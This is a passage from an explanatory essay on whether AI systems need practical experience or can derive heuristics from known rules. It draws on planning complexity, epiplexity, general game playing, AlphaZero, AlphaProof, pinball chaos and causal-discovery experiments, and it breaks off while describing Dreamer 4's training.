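A class of problems counts as hard if its hardest members are hard, even if most are easy. Blocksworld tasks are among the easy ones because, as Bylander points out, a planner can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. But finding the shortest Blocksworld plan is NP-hard, which means that every known general method can take exponential time. For the relaxed tasks that FF uses, finding some plan is also quick, but finding the shortest is NP-hard.

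Heuristics need not be right every time, either. Bylander set them aside because he wanted methods that solve every case efficiently, but he called them a valid approach where partial or approximate solutions are acceptable. He also cited his finding that most planning tasks are easy under certain assumptions about how they arise. Real tasks in factories or logistics may not fit those assumptions, so the finding is weak evidence about them. The heuristics that language models wrote are better evidence, since they solved hundreds of competition tasks in a planning language that can also express Bylander's hardest tasks.

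The rule for choosing each step of a plan can be short even when the plan is exponentially long. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Twenty discs take at least 1,048,575 moves, but the player can choose every move by a simple rule: move the smallest disc on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and make the only legal move with another disc on the turns in between.

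A game with a large number of positions can also have a quick rule for finding out who is winning. Fraenkel (1996), in *Scenic Trails Ascending from Sea-Level Nim to Alpine Chess*, describes a relative of Nim in which players may take at most three matches from a pile at a time. A player replaces each pile by its remainder after division by 4 and then applies the Nim test for even columns. Piles of 8, 7, 6 and 5 leave 0, 3, 2 and 1, so the player about to move will lose against correct play. Ten piles of 99 matches allow 10^20 positions, but a player can apply the rule to the opening position in seconds. All ten remainders are 3, and ten is even, so the player about to move loses again.

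People found this rule by reasoning about the game, as Ruthenis's view predicts. However, Fraenkel warns that slight changes to such games can make the analysis much harder. Fraenkel (2006) argues that the number of possible moves cannot be what makes chess hard, because Nim can have more. But he thinks it unlikely that chess has a similarly easy winning strategy, partly because generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete. That result is only suggestive, because it covers boards of every size and implies nothing definite about the standard 8×8 board.

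### Simple rules with complicated policies

Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built environments with very simple rules in which the best policy is too complicated for an ordinary neural network to store. In their main example, a situation is a number s between 0 and 1, and there are two actions:

action 0: s′ = 2s mod 1

action 1: s′ = 2s + 2⁻ⁿ mod 1

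Here "mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part, and n is roughly the number of future steps that matter. The value of n is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so γ = 0.9 gives n = 10.

Action 0 doubles the number, which in binary moves its digits one place to the left, and drops the digit that crosses the point, so 0.10110 becomes 0.0110. Action 1 does the same and then adds 1 in the nth place. With n = 4, it turns 0.10110 into 0.0111. The system receives a reward of 1 whenever the first digit after the point is 1, minus a small penalty for using action 1. Every digit eventually reaches that place, so turning a 0 into a 1 brings a later reward. The best policy is to take action 1 whenever digit n + 1 is 0.

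Plotted on a graph, the effect of each action consists of at most three straight lines. The best policy switches between the two actions so often that it has 2ⁿ⁺¹ separate pieces, which is 2,048 for n = 10 and about 2.5 × 10^30 for n = 100. Dong and colleagues proved that the number of pieces grows exponentially with n even for policies that earn only 92% of the best possible reward, as long as they are made of straight pieces. To represent such a policy, a neural network with a fixed number of layers would need a width that grows exponentially with n.

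"Check digit n + 1" is still a very short heuristic, and someone who thinks about the digits can derive it from the rules. The policy is complicated only for a system that has to store it as a graph. So a simple rule may exist even if a network cannot store the results of its practice.

To find out whether such environments are rare, Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 at random, with at most four straight pieces for each action and a horizon of ten steps. In 8.6% of them, the best policy had more than 100 pieces. When they generated environments in a way that made complicated policies more likely, the best policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7% of them.

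They then tried to learn one randomly generated environment, whose best policy had 765 pieces, by trial and error. A standard method called DQN fell well short of the best reward, even with 16,384 artificial neurons and a million practice runs. It came close once the program used a learned model of the environment to look three steps ahead before consulting the network. Looking ahead made up for the network's limited capacity, which more practice could not have done.

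This favours calculating from the structure over storing the results of trial and error. But Dong and colleagues tried several simulated robots and found no realistic environment in which a large enough network could not match the best known results. Looking ahead also takes time at every decision.

### How a calculation can be informative

Anyone who knows the rules of arithmetic can still learn something by multiplying two long numbers. The usual mathematical measures of information cannot account for this. One of them is Kolmogorov complexity, the K in Lewandowski and colleagues' theorem, which is the length of the shortest program that produces something. If a procedure f computes a heuristic H from the environment's structure E and the goal G, then

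K(H) ≤ K(E) + K(G) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. By this measure, a heuristic computed from short rules by a short procedure contains very little information, even if the computation takes a thousand years.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the puzzle with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess from the rules by self-play. The rules fit in a few hundred bytes and the learning procedure is also short, so the resulting network has low Kolmogorov complexity (K), even though it contains tens of millions of numbers. Yet it seems absurd to say that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. The paper attributes this mismatch to K's assumption of an observer with unlimited time, who could compute the best moves from the rules and so would learn nothing from a list of them.

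Logical depth, which Charles Bennett introduced in 1988, is the number of steps that a nearly shortest program needs to produce something. A record of a million coin tosses is shallow, because the shortest program contains the record and prints it. A list of winning moves for a million Nim positions is also fairly shallow, because a short program can compute it quickly. A similar list for chess is probably very deep, because a short program could produce it by searching every possible game but would run for an astronomically long time. Someone who receives the list doesn't have to repeat that computation.

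Logical depth measures how long something took to make, but not how much a learner with limited time can get out of it. For that, Finzi and colleagues start with a time limit and consider every program P that can predict some data X within it. They choose the program with the smallest total of

length of P + average of log₂(1 / P(X))

where P(X) is the probability that the program gives to what actually happens. The second term is the number of bits needed to correct the program's predictions. An outcome to which it gave a probability of one half costs one bit, and one to which it gave an eighth costs three. For the winning program, the second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random. The first term, the length of the program itself, is the epiplexity. It measures how much structure an observer with this much time can learn.

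A million coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no prediction is better than "each side is equally likely". The output of a good random-number generator scores about the same on both measures because, although a short program determines every digit, nobody can find the pattern in a reasonable time. So a long computation does not always produce something a learner can use.

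### Three rules for a row of cells

Finzi and colleagues tested these ideas on one-dimensional cellular automata, which are relatives of the Game of Life. Each automaton is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules. The researchers trained transformers, the kind of neural network used in language models, to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. They estimated epiplexity from the number of bits needed to describe what a network had learned.

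Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so after 48 steps the row is the original one moved 48 places to the right. The networks learned this quickly, and both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were low. Under rule 30, the networks made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was as high as possible and epiplexity was close to zero. Under rule 54, a cell changes if at least one neighbour is 1. The networks kept improving with more computing power, and epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short, so their length did not determine how much there was to learn.

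In a second experiment, the networks had to predict 64 steps of rule 54. Some gave the final row directly, while others wrote out 16 rows on the way, one for every four steps. With little computing power, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose as they grew. Finzi and colleagues think these networks were learning to recognise moving patterns, called gliders, and what happens when gliders collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, the networks that wrote out the steps suddenly did better, and the epiplexity fell sharply. They had probably learned the short rule and were applying it repeatedly.

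Knowledge about gliders is a heuristic because it saves running the automaton step by step. It follows entirely from rule 54, and a network with enough computing power could do without it. This is good evidence that heuristics can be valuable without adding any facts to the rules, but weaker evidence about how to acquire them. The networks learned from examples that a program had computed, and nobody tested whether they could have found the gliders by reasoning about the rule.

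### Self-play in language models

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies epiplexity to language models that train themselves. In the systems it discusses, one language model invents tasks, solves them and judges the solutions. All three draw on what the model already contains, so they create no new information in the standard sense. They can still create something to learn, because inventing a problem or checking an answer is often easier than finding the answer, and the model can gain skill by training on the checked answers.

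In practice, such systems often stop improving after a few rounds. Liu and colleagues cite one that began to set itself trivial problems, such as writing a function that returns its input unchanged. They recommend that systems also look for outside information, because a closed loop has only a finite amount to draw on. This is sensible for a language model, whose knowledge of the world is incomplete. But the trivial problems came from a poor choice of what to practise, not from a lack of correct rules, since a computer can reliably check whether a function returns its input.

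### A circuit in a sealed box

In an online discussion, an alignment researcher described a case where trial and error seems unavoidable. Somebody seals a random circuit of 20 logic gates in a box, and an observer can see only which inputs produce which outputs. (A logic gate combines signals, for instance by switching on only if both its inputs are on.) The researcher argued that at some point the observer, however clever, can only guess and check.

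Suppose the box has ten switches and one lamp, and every gate is of the same type, with two inputs. A patient person could try all 1,024 switch settings in an afternoon and record which ones light the lamp. Further trials would add nothing to that record. But there are about 10^44 ways to connect the gates, many of them equivalent, and finding one that fits the record could take an enormous amount of guessing, all of which can be done on paper. The observer needs experience, their own or somebody else's, to learn what the box does, and computation to find a circuit that explains it.

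If the observer has the wiring diagram from the start, as Ruthenis's argument assumes, they can work out in 20 small steps whether a given setting lights the lamp. Finding a setting that does might still take many attempts, but these can also be made on paper. The example therefore shows that guessing can be unavoidable, but not that the guesses have to be tested on the real box.

Finzi and colleagues measured how much computing power similar guessing takes. They ran rule 30 for four steps on rows of 32 cells, hid up to five of the starting cells from a network and trained it to predict the result. The network eventually predicted as well as is possible without the hidden cells, but the computing power it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. We would expect this growth if the network tried every combination of hidden cells, of which there are 32 for five cells, and discarded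 those that did not fit the part of the result it had already been given.

### Does simulated practice count as experience?

When the rules are known but no short derivation is available, the usual remedy is simulated practice. Both sides can claim it as support.

Those who agree with Ruthenis can point out that simulated practice, like the games Michie's program played against itself, adds no information to the rules and only calculates what follows from them, however many games are played.

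The other side can reply that this makes the claim too easy to satisfy. People who say that skill comes from practice usually mean that a learner has to try many actions and keep the ones that work, and self-play fits that description. Michie added and removed beads in the same way whether the program's opponent was Michie or another copy of the program. If the program learned by trial and error in both cases, it seems arbitrary to count only the games against Michie as learning from experience.

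Ruthenis is right about where the information comes from, but the defenders of practice are often right about how a system turns that information into skill. Ruthenis also makes a stronger claim by describing general intelligence as a generator of heuristics that needs little trial and error. A program that needs millions of simulated games doesn't fit that description, even if it never practices outside the simulation.

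How much trial and error a system needs depends on the problem and the method as well as on what the system knows. The rules were complete for both the Nim-like game and tic-tac-toe. One can prove the winning rule of the Nim-like game without playing the game, but Michie's program played itself hundreds of times before it was good at tic-tac-toe.

Whether simulated practice counts as calculation or as practice depends on why someone is asking. Ruthenis wanted to know whether an AI could master a dangerous technology without a series of visible failures. For that purpose, simulated practice counts as calculation, because failures inside an accurate simulation happen out of sight. It counts as practice for someone who has to pay for the computers or wait for the result, because every trial takes time.

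## Game and mathematics systems that were given the rules

A program given the rules of chess, Go or formal proof has a complete description of its environment, except for how a particular opponent behaves. If it still needs practice, it must need it to work out what follows from the rules. Researchers have built many such programs, with practice ranging from none to tens of millions of games.

### Chess endings solved backward

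In the 1980s Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, computed perfect play for some chess endings without a single practice game. His method, retrograde analysis, starts from finished positions and works backward. The Chessprogramming wiki describes his 1986 version, in which the program builds up two lists. For an ending that White is trying to win, it works roughly like this:

1. List every position in which Black is in checkmate.
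2. Find every position in which White is to move and can reach a position on Black's list of losses. White wins these.
3. Find every position in which Black is to move and every legal move leads to one of White's wins. Black loses these.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new positions until no more turn up.

White cannot force a win from any position still missing from the lists. The program also records how many moves each win takes, so a player who looks up every move in the finished table plays perfectly.

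The same calculation would solve all of chess given enough time, but endings have far fewer positions. Five pieces can be arranged on a chessboard in about 900 million ways, and each additional piece multiplies that number by almost 60. By 2005, programmers had completed the tables for all endings with up to six pieces.

Thompson's tables corrected some verdicts that players had reached through long experience. The best-known case is the ending of king and two bishops against king and knight. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive set-up for the knight, and for more than a century chess books taught that a defender who reached it could draw. The table showed that the bishops win from nearly every position, including that one, though the win can take 66 moves. According to the blog post *can we solve chess one day* (2010), some endings that players had thought drawn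 take more than 100 perfect moves to win.

Experience was a poor guide to the two-bishops ending because players had so little of it. The English grandmaster Raymond Keene was one of the few to have reached and won the ending in an international tournament, in a 1975 game that lasted 17 hours. In *Brace of bishops*, Keene (1991) called it "fiendishly complicated". Players who failed to win it could not tell whether a win was impossible or would just take many moves. In a tournament, the old verdict of a draw is still sometimes right, because a player can usually claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

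An endgame table gives the best move in each position but no reason for it. After playing through a 262-move win that Thompson found among the six-piece endings, the chess writer Tim Krabbé said that a grandmaster understands such moves no better than a beginner. So retrograde analysis produces a perfect policy without producing a rule of thumb that a person could remember.

### Programs that meet a game for the first time

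Thompson knew which game he was working on, but programmers in general game playing don't know which games their programs will play. *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) describes an annual contest, founded in 2005, in which programs receive the rules of a game shortly before they play it. The games have included checkers on a cylindrical board and tic-tac-toe on nine boards at once.

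Programs receive the rules in a logical language that has no built-in notion of a board or a piece. Tic-tac-toe takes fewer than 50 lines to describe, and chess takes several hundred. The organisers also scramble every name except the language's keywords, so a program cannot recognise a queen by the word "queen" (Björnsson and Finnsson, 2009, *CADIAPLAYER*). Each program has a fixed time to study the rules and then a fixed time for each move.

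The first two winners built an evaluation function from the rules and used it to guide a search. Jim Clune's Cluneplayer won in 2005. *Heuristic Evaluation Functions for General Game Playing* (Clune, 2007) describes a later version that applied the idea behind problem relaxation. It replaced the game with a much simpler one consisting only of the payoff, how many moves each side has available, and how close the game is to ending. It then used the exact value of the simple game as an estimate for the real one.

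To find out what to measure, the program scanned the rules for expressions it could turn into numbers, such as how many black kings are on the board. It then explored the game with random moves and calculated a "stability" for each number:

stability = variance over all sampled positions ÷ average squared change from one position to the next

The program discarded any number with low stability, meaning one that changes sharply from move to move. In Othello, a single move can flip many discs, so the total number of discs is a poor guide to who is winning. A disc in a corner, however, can never be flipped. After 30 minutes of analysis on a laptop, the program ignored the total and counted only discs in the corners and along the edges.

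For chess, two hours of analysis gave these values, based on how much each piece adds to a player's choice of moves:

| Piece | Cluneplayer's value | Scaled so that a queen is worth 9 | Traditional value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 0.097 | 9.0 | 9 |
| Rook | 0.092 | 8.5 | 5 |
| Bishop | 0.042 | 3.9 | 3 |
| Knight | 0.039 | 3.6 | 3 |
| Pawn | 0.004 | 0.4 | 1 |

The program ranked the pieces in the traditional order, but it greatly overrated rooks and underrated pawns, presumably because a pawn has few moves and its value lies largely in the chance of becoming a queen. The values were still useful. Clune matched the program against a copy that scored each position as if the game had just ended, and the original won every point at chess and 75% at Othello. It used random play to measure how each game behaves, but did not learn from wins and losses.

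Fluxplayer, the 2006 winner, used no practice games. It measured how nearly a position satisfied the rules' description of a win (Schiffel and Thielscher 2007, *Fluxplayer*). Suppose the goal is to have block A on block B, B on C, and C on the table. In ordinary logic, this goal is false until all three conditions hold, so its truth value can't guide a search toward it. Fluxplayer used fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. If each condition counts as 0.9 when it holds and 0.1 when it doesn't, and the program multiplies the three values, a position scores 0.009 with one condition met, 0.081 with two and 0.729 with all three.

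Multiplying the scores of a goal's conditions fails for long goals, because seven conditions that all hold would score only 0.48, which is closer to false than to true. Fluxplayer therefore set a minimum score for goals that were fully met. It also looked for boards and number scales in the rules, so that it could give a piece more credit for being two squares from its target than for being six squares away. It did poorly when the goal's conditions looked the same in every position its search could reach, because the score then did not distinguish good moves from bad ones.

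### Why random games won

CadiaPlayer, by Yngvi Björnsson and Hilmar Finnsson of Reykjavík University, won in 2007, 2008 and 2012 with a different method. Before each move it played out as many complete games as it could, scored each by the game's rules, and chose the move with the best average result. It had no evaluation function. *A Model of Two-Player Evaluation Functions* had already proposed that the average result of random play from a position is a good estimate of that position's value.

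Purely random games waste most of their time on bad moves, so CadiaPlayer kept a record of its results and, in positions it had already met, chose the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + C √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Q(s, a) is the average result so far of move a in position s, on a scale from 0 to 100. N(s) is the number of simulated games that have passed through s, and N(s, a) is the number in which the program chose move a there. The constant C was 40. If one move has averaged 60 over 100 games and another has averaged 50 over 10, the first scores about 69 and the second about 77, so the program tries the second again. Each further try shrinks that move's bonus, and the program soon stops choosing a move that keeps doing badly.

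Finnsson and Björnsson (2008) report in *Simulation-Based Approach to General Game Playing* that CadiaPlayer played more than 40 kinds of game during the four weeks of preliminary rounds in 2007. In the second half of those rounds, which had harder games, it took over 85% of the available points, while its closest rivals all took well under 70%. The preliminaries are better evidence than the finals, which had only a handful of games and where Finnsson and Björnsson admit to some luck.

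The earlier programs could go wrong because their developers had to decide in advance which kinds of features might matter in a game. The last game of the 2006 contest was a version of checkers in which players must capture when they can. Cluneplayer gave great weight to limiting its opponent's choice of moves, and the surest way to do that was to offer the opponent pieces to take. It therefore gave its pieces away, usually with no chance of capturing anything in return. A program that plays simulated games to the end detects that this strategy loses.

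Simulated games can mislead a program too. In Breakthrough, where players race to the far side of a board, the program CadiaPlayer tended to advance a piece to a square where the opponent could simply capture it. Capturing was the only reply that didn't lose, but the simulated opponents moved at random and usually chose another, so the advance looked better than it was. Finnsson and Björnsson had the program also keep an average result for each move across all the positions where it had occurred, and try moves with good averages first. The new version won 90% of its games against the old one. It had learned a heuristic, to capture on that square, from games it simulated during the match.

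By 2013 almost every program in the field used some form of this method, but studying the rules could still help. Genesereth and Björnsson give the example of a game that consists of several independent games played side by side. If a player has ten options in each of two such games, a program that doesn't notice the division faces 100 combinations at every turn. A program can often find the division in time proportional to the length of the rules, however many positions the game has. No program had yet used this effectively in the contest.

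### AlphaZero and MuZero

CadiaPlayer forgot what it had learned when a match ended. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, used a similar search but stored the results in a neural network. For each position, the network gives a probability for every move, p, and an expected result, v, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, explain, it begins with random settings and improves in a loop:

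1. **Search.** Before each move, the program explores 800 lines of play. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions or that it has seldom tried. The network's estimate v replaces CadiaPlayer's random finish.
2. **Self-play.** The program picks a move, with probabilities π that depend on how often the search chose each one. It plays both sides until the game ends with a result z.
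3. **Training.** The program adjusts the network's settings, θ, to reduce the error below, and the next games use the new network.

error = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network mispredicted the result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search, and the third keeps the settings from growing too large. The loop works because the search looks further ahead than the network alone. Training brings the network's immediate guesses closer to what the search took 800 steps to find, so the next search starts from better guesses.

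| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Time to overtake an earlier program | 4 hours (Stockfish) | under 2 hours (Elmo) | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) |
| Final match of 100 games (wins / draws / losses) | 28 / 72 / 0 against Stockfish | 90 / 2 / 8 against Elmo | 60 / – / 40 against AlphaGo Zero |

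The times were short because about 5,000 specialised chips produced the games in parallel. A person playing one game an hour without stopping would need about 5,000 years to play 44 million.

AlphaZero played none of these games against a person and saw no human games. It was given the rules, a network laid out like the board and a few practical settings, such as the typical number of legal moves. It was given no piece values or opening moves, yet during training it came to play each of the 12 most popular human openings. Stockfish's developers had built its scoring formula from human chess knowledge and tuned it over years. In chess, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, so the network's evaluations made up for examining almost 900 times fewer positions.

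People tried to write heuristics for Go directly, but according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, no scientist found successful ones because the game is too subtle, and programs had to learn from game records or self-play. This is good evidence that Go heuristics are hard for people to derive, but weaker evidence that they would be hard for a better reasoner, since they follow from the rules and AlphaZero learned them without any other information about the game.

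Unlike AlphaZero, its successor MuZero could not use the rules in its search. It played in a game program that showed it the legal moves in the actual position and reported the result, and from these games it learned its own model to search with. The model predicted only what the search needed, such as promising moves and the expected result, and did not reproduce the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi after a comparable amount of training, and it also learned dozens of Atari video games without being given their rules.

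MuZero needed practical experience, while AlphaZero, which was given the rules, did not. But knowing the rules does not seem to have greatly reduced how much AlphaZero had to play, because learning what a move does in these games is easier than learning which move is good. MuZero learned both the rules' effects and how to win in about the same amount of training as AlphaZero.

### Proofs

Writing a formal proof resembles playing a one-player game. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, the position is what remains to be proved, a move is a proof step, and the checker rejects illegal moves. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system inspired by AlphaZero that learned to play this game by trial and error.

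Unlike AlphaZero, it first trained on human examples, about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written. It then generated a hundred million proofs of its own. (The supplement to the paper by Hubert and colleagues lists the human material as 300,000 single steps, each paired with the position before it.) A likely reason for starting with human proofs is that a program can learn from the result of even a random chess game, whereas random proof steps hardly ever complete a proof. The developers did not show that starting from the rules alone would fail.

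People also influenced what AlphaProof practised on. Nature Asia (2025) reports that its training used 80 million problem statements that software had translated into formal language. Together with a separate geometry program, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. Google DeepMind (2024) explains that during the contest, AlphaProof generated variations of the problems and trained on them until it could solve the originals. It needed this additional practice, which was again simulated, to solve the hardest problems, even though it knew the rules and had practised on millions of other problems.

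In September 2026 an OpenAI system solved a far harder problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents running on one unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours. A second model then translated the proof into Lean and checked it in 17 hours.

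The agents did not need experiments with a real fluid. Such experiments could not have settled the question, because it is about what the equations imply, and real water never reaches infinite speed. The agents had the equations from the start, so this is a clear case of a system using a known structure to get an important and unexpected result that people had failed to get in decades of trying.

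The system may still have relied on trial and error. The agents could run code, and they produced about 130 billion tokens of output on the problem, roughly as much text as a million books. Staff told some groups to look for a proof that flows stay smooth and others to look for a breakdown, so at least some groups were bound to fail. Another group of nearly 100 agents had first solved an easier problem, about fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI gave that solution to the Navier–Stokes agents. Staff also used a program to collect each group's most useful ideas and share them with the others. This is much like learning from practice, although the agents worked only in writing and code.

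The agents also had more than the equations to work from. Their model had trained on human mathematics, and they could read a stored copy of the internet. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that they also worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of adopting a method that he and Levent Alpöge had been using, and that OpenAI's full solution followed a similar one. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the two mathematicians' use of its products helped to improve its models. The result is therefore poor evidence about how far a system could get from the equations without anyone else's earlier attempts.

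### When simulated practice was necessary

None of these systems except MuZero, which had to learn its model, needed to act in an unknown environment. Avoiding this was easiest in games such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In these games, a move chosen against the best possible reply works at least as well against any other reply, so a program can play both sides without studying a real opponent. This reasoning fails in games with more than two players, or where players can gain by cooperating, because the rules don't determine how the others will behave. Genesereth and Björnsson point out that an opponent in their contest might not be rational, or might have crashed.

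Most of the systems needed large-scale trial and error in simulation. Endgame tables are the main exception, because Thompson's program could examine every position. AlphaZero had too many positions to examine, so it used self-play to sample the ones that matter most. Fluxplayer avoided both exhaustive examination and sampling by deriving its heuristic from the game's goal, but a year later it lost the title to a program that used sampling.

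These cases show what worked, but they don't rule out other methods. Simulated games are easy to run, and once programs that learned from them began to win, researchers had less reason to look for better ways of deriving heuristics from rules. The amount of practice also depended on how good the heuristics had to be. Cluneplayer needed two hours on a laptop to rank the chess pieces correctly by value, while AlphaZero needed millions of games to beat Stockfish.

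## Whether structure can be learned without acting

MuZero had to play games to learn what its moves did, and most systems outside games also have to act to learn what their actions do. If acting is the only way to learn an environment's structure, an AI needs practical experience, even if it could then work out the heuristics by thinking.

### The pinball dispute

Commenters on *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* debated this question using pinball as an example. One cited a calculation from Jeffrey Heninger's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), published by the research group AI Impacts. Heninger simplifies the game to a ball bouncing among three round bumpers on a flat, frictionless table. The rules are simple, because the ball travels in a straight line and leaves each bumper at the same angle it arrived at.

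The difficulty is that small errors grow. A ball that is slightly off course hits the curved bumper at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a slightly different way. If R is the radius of a bumper and L the shortest distance between two bumpers, a sideways error of e changes the angle of the surface by at least e/R. Reflection doubles this change, and the two possible paths then spread apart over a distance of at least L:

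new error ≥ (2L / R) × old error

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold at every bounce. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a bumper, so nobody could tell whether the ball would hit the next one. Using better instruments to make the initial error a million times smaller would extend the prediction by fewer than nine bounces, and quantum mechanics prevents anyone from reducing the error much below the size of an atom.

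Heninger concludes that even the greatest intelligence couldn't predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces. Practice doesn't remove this limit, because someone who has played for fifty years still can't place a ball with atomic precision. A player can still know the structure of an unpredictable environment, just as a backgammon player knows the probabilities of the dice without knowing the next roll.

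Good heuristics exist even for pinball. Heninger notes that professionals keep the ball away from the bumpers by catching it on the flippers and aiming for ramps that score points and return the ball. Anyone who had done the calculation could work out that it is best to avoid the bumpers. A comment in the online discussion *superintelligence is not omniscience* makes the more general argument that intelligence lies less in predicting chaos than in steering toward situations where one's actions have reliable effects. Another post, *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, objects that arguments from chaos would apply equally to people, who do manage to make plans.

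The commenter on Ruthenis's post also argued that an AI with only a photograph of a particular table could not play at expert level on its first attempt. Real tables have uneven surfaces and worn bumpers, and the photograph does not contain these details. This is right, but unlike chaos, this limit comes from facts that someone can find out. The commenter suggested using a camera to record a ball rolling over the whole table and into the bumpers from several directions and at several speeds. This would replace most of the thousands of games that a person would need.

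Ruthenis replied that no practical experience is necessary if sensors can gather the information, and that the commenter seemed to agree. Their agreement depends on using "practical experience" loosely. Rolling a ball across a table to see where it goes is practical experience in the strict sense, although it isn't practice at winning. A laser scan of the surface is closer to just watching, but it might not show how springy a worn bumper is until something hits the bumper. Ruthenis is right that the AI doesn't need to play pinball, but it or someone else may still have to act on the table.

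Ruthenis also distinguished the table from the laws of physics. Everything we observe carries some evidence about the laws, so we may already have enough data to infer them, whereas the wear on one bumper leaves few traces elsewhere. Another commenter answered that knowing the laws is not enough, because nobody can simulate a large system from them in a reasonable time. Engineers need coarser models, and much of their experimenting goes into finding these and learning where they hold. Newton's mechanics is such a model for the planets, but rocket engines and stock markets have no equally simple one. For such systems, experiments make up for a lack of computing power, as wind tunnel tests do.

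### Why watching may not be enough

Astronomers learned a great deal about the planets by watching them, though they could not move them. But a heuristic has to predict the result of an action, and watching may not reveal that. For example, a barometer falls before a storm, but pushing its needle down does not bring rain.

Suppose that two events, A and B, often occur together. The probability of seeing both has two equivalent forms:

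P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B)

The left side fits a world in which A influences B, and the right side a world in which B influences A. Any record of how often the events occur fits both worlds equally well, but only in the first would causing A affect B. An experimenter can tell the two apart by intervening, for example by deciding at random when A happens. A's usual causes then no longer determine when it happens, so if B still tends to accompany A, A must influence B.

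*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) gives the number of experiments needed to find out which of N quantities directly influence which others. With three quantities, there are 25 possible patterns of influence. Suppose that warmth in a greenhouse increases damp, and that both encourage mould. A gardener who only watches will find a direct link between every pair, since each link remains when the third quantity stays the same. That rules out 19 of the patterns, leaving six that have the same links but in different directions.

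The gardener now sets the damp at random. Mould changes with the damp, so damp influences mould. Warmth does not change, so the link between warmth and damp must run from warmth to damp. Warmth must then also influence mould, because the opposite direction would create a loop. This one intervention settles the direction of all three links. With a less lucky choice, such as spreading mould at random, neither warmth nor damp would have changed, and the gardener would have needed a second intervention to find out which of the two influences the other.

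If each experiment randomises a single quantity, N − 1 experiments are always enough to learn the structure relating N quantities, and in the worst case all of them are necessary. An experimenter who can randomise many quantities at once needs at most log₂ N + 1, with the logarithm rounded down. For a thousand quantities, this lowers the maximum from 999 experiments to 10.

To apply the method to eight quantities, the gardener numbers them from 000 to 111 in binary. In three experiments, the gardener randomises those whose first digit is 1, then those whose second digit is 1, then those whose third digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, some experiment randomises one quantity and not the other. A fourth round, in which the gardener only observes, shows which pairs are linked at all.

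These numbers are small, but they hold only if there are no feedback loops, no hidden cause affects two of the quantities, and the experimenter has enough data to recognise every association. Hospitals and economies rarely meet these conditions. However, the experiments don't have to be attempts to achieve the goal, and a system that can read about the results doesn't have to run the experiments itself.

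A system can even learn how to experiment from records of experiments it didn't run. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained a neural network to imitate an expert program that experimented on five quantities, A to E. In each episode, the expert changed every quantity in turn, observed the effects, and used the results to maximize one of them. The network saw only the records, and D never influenced E in any of them, even indirectly.

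The researchers then let the network act in new systems where D was the strongest influence on E. It carried out the experiments, detected the influence and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal ones more closely than those of simple rules such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. The network had therefore used only offline data to learn a heuristic for discovering structure. But it still had to intervene during the test, because observation alone could not reveal the new influence.

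Lampinen and colleagues also gave a language model trained only on text a similar task in words, with four worked examples. It could apply the strategy to a new kind of case, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. They point out that the results of an experiment are still experimental evidence when someone else reads about them. Language models learn from many such reports, so they have access to far more than passive observations.

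### Diamonds from other people's play

Minecraft is a video game in which players dig, build and make tools in a randomly generated world. Finding a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, the first program to obtain diamonds after learning only from previously collected (offline) data.

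The data consisted of 2,541 hours of video of paid players, with a record of their actions. Dreamer 4 learned in three stages:

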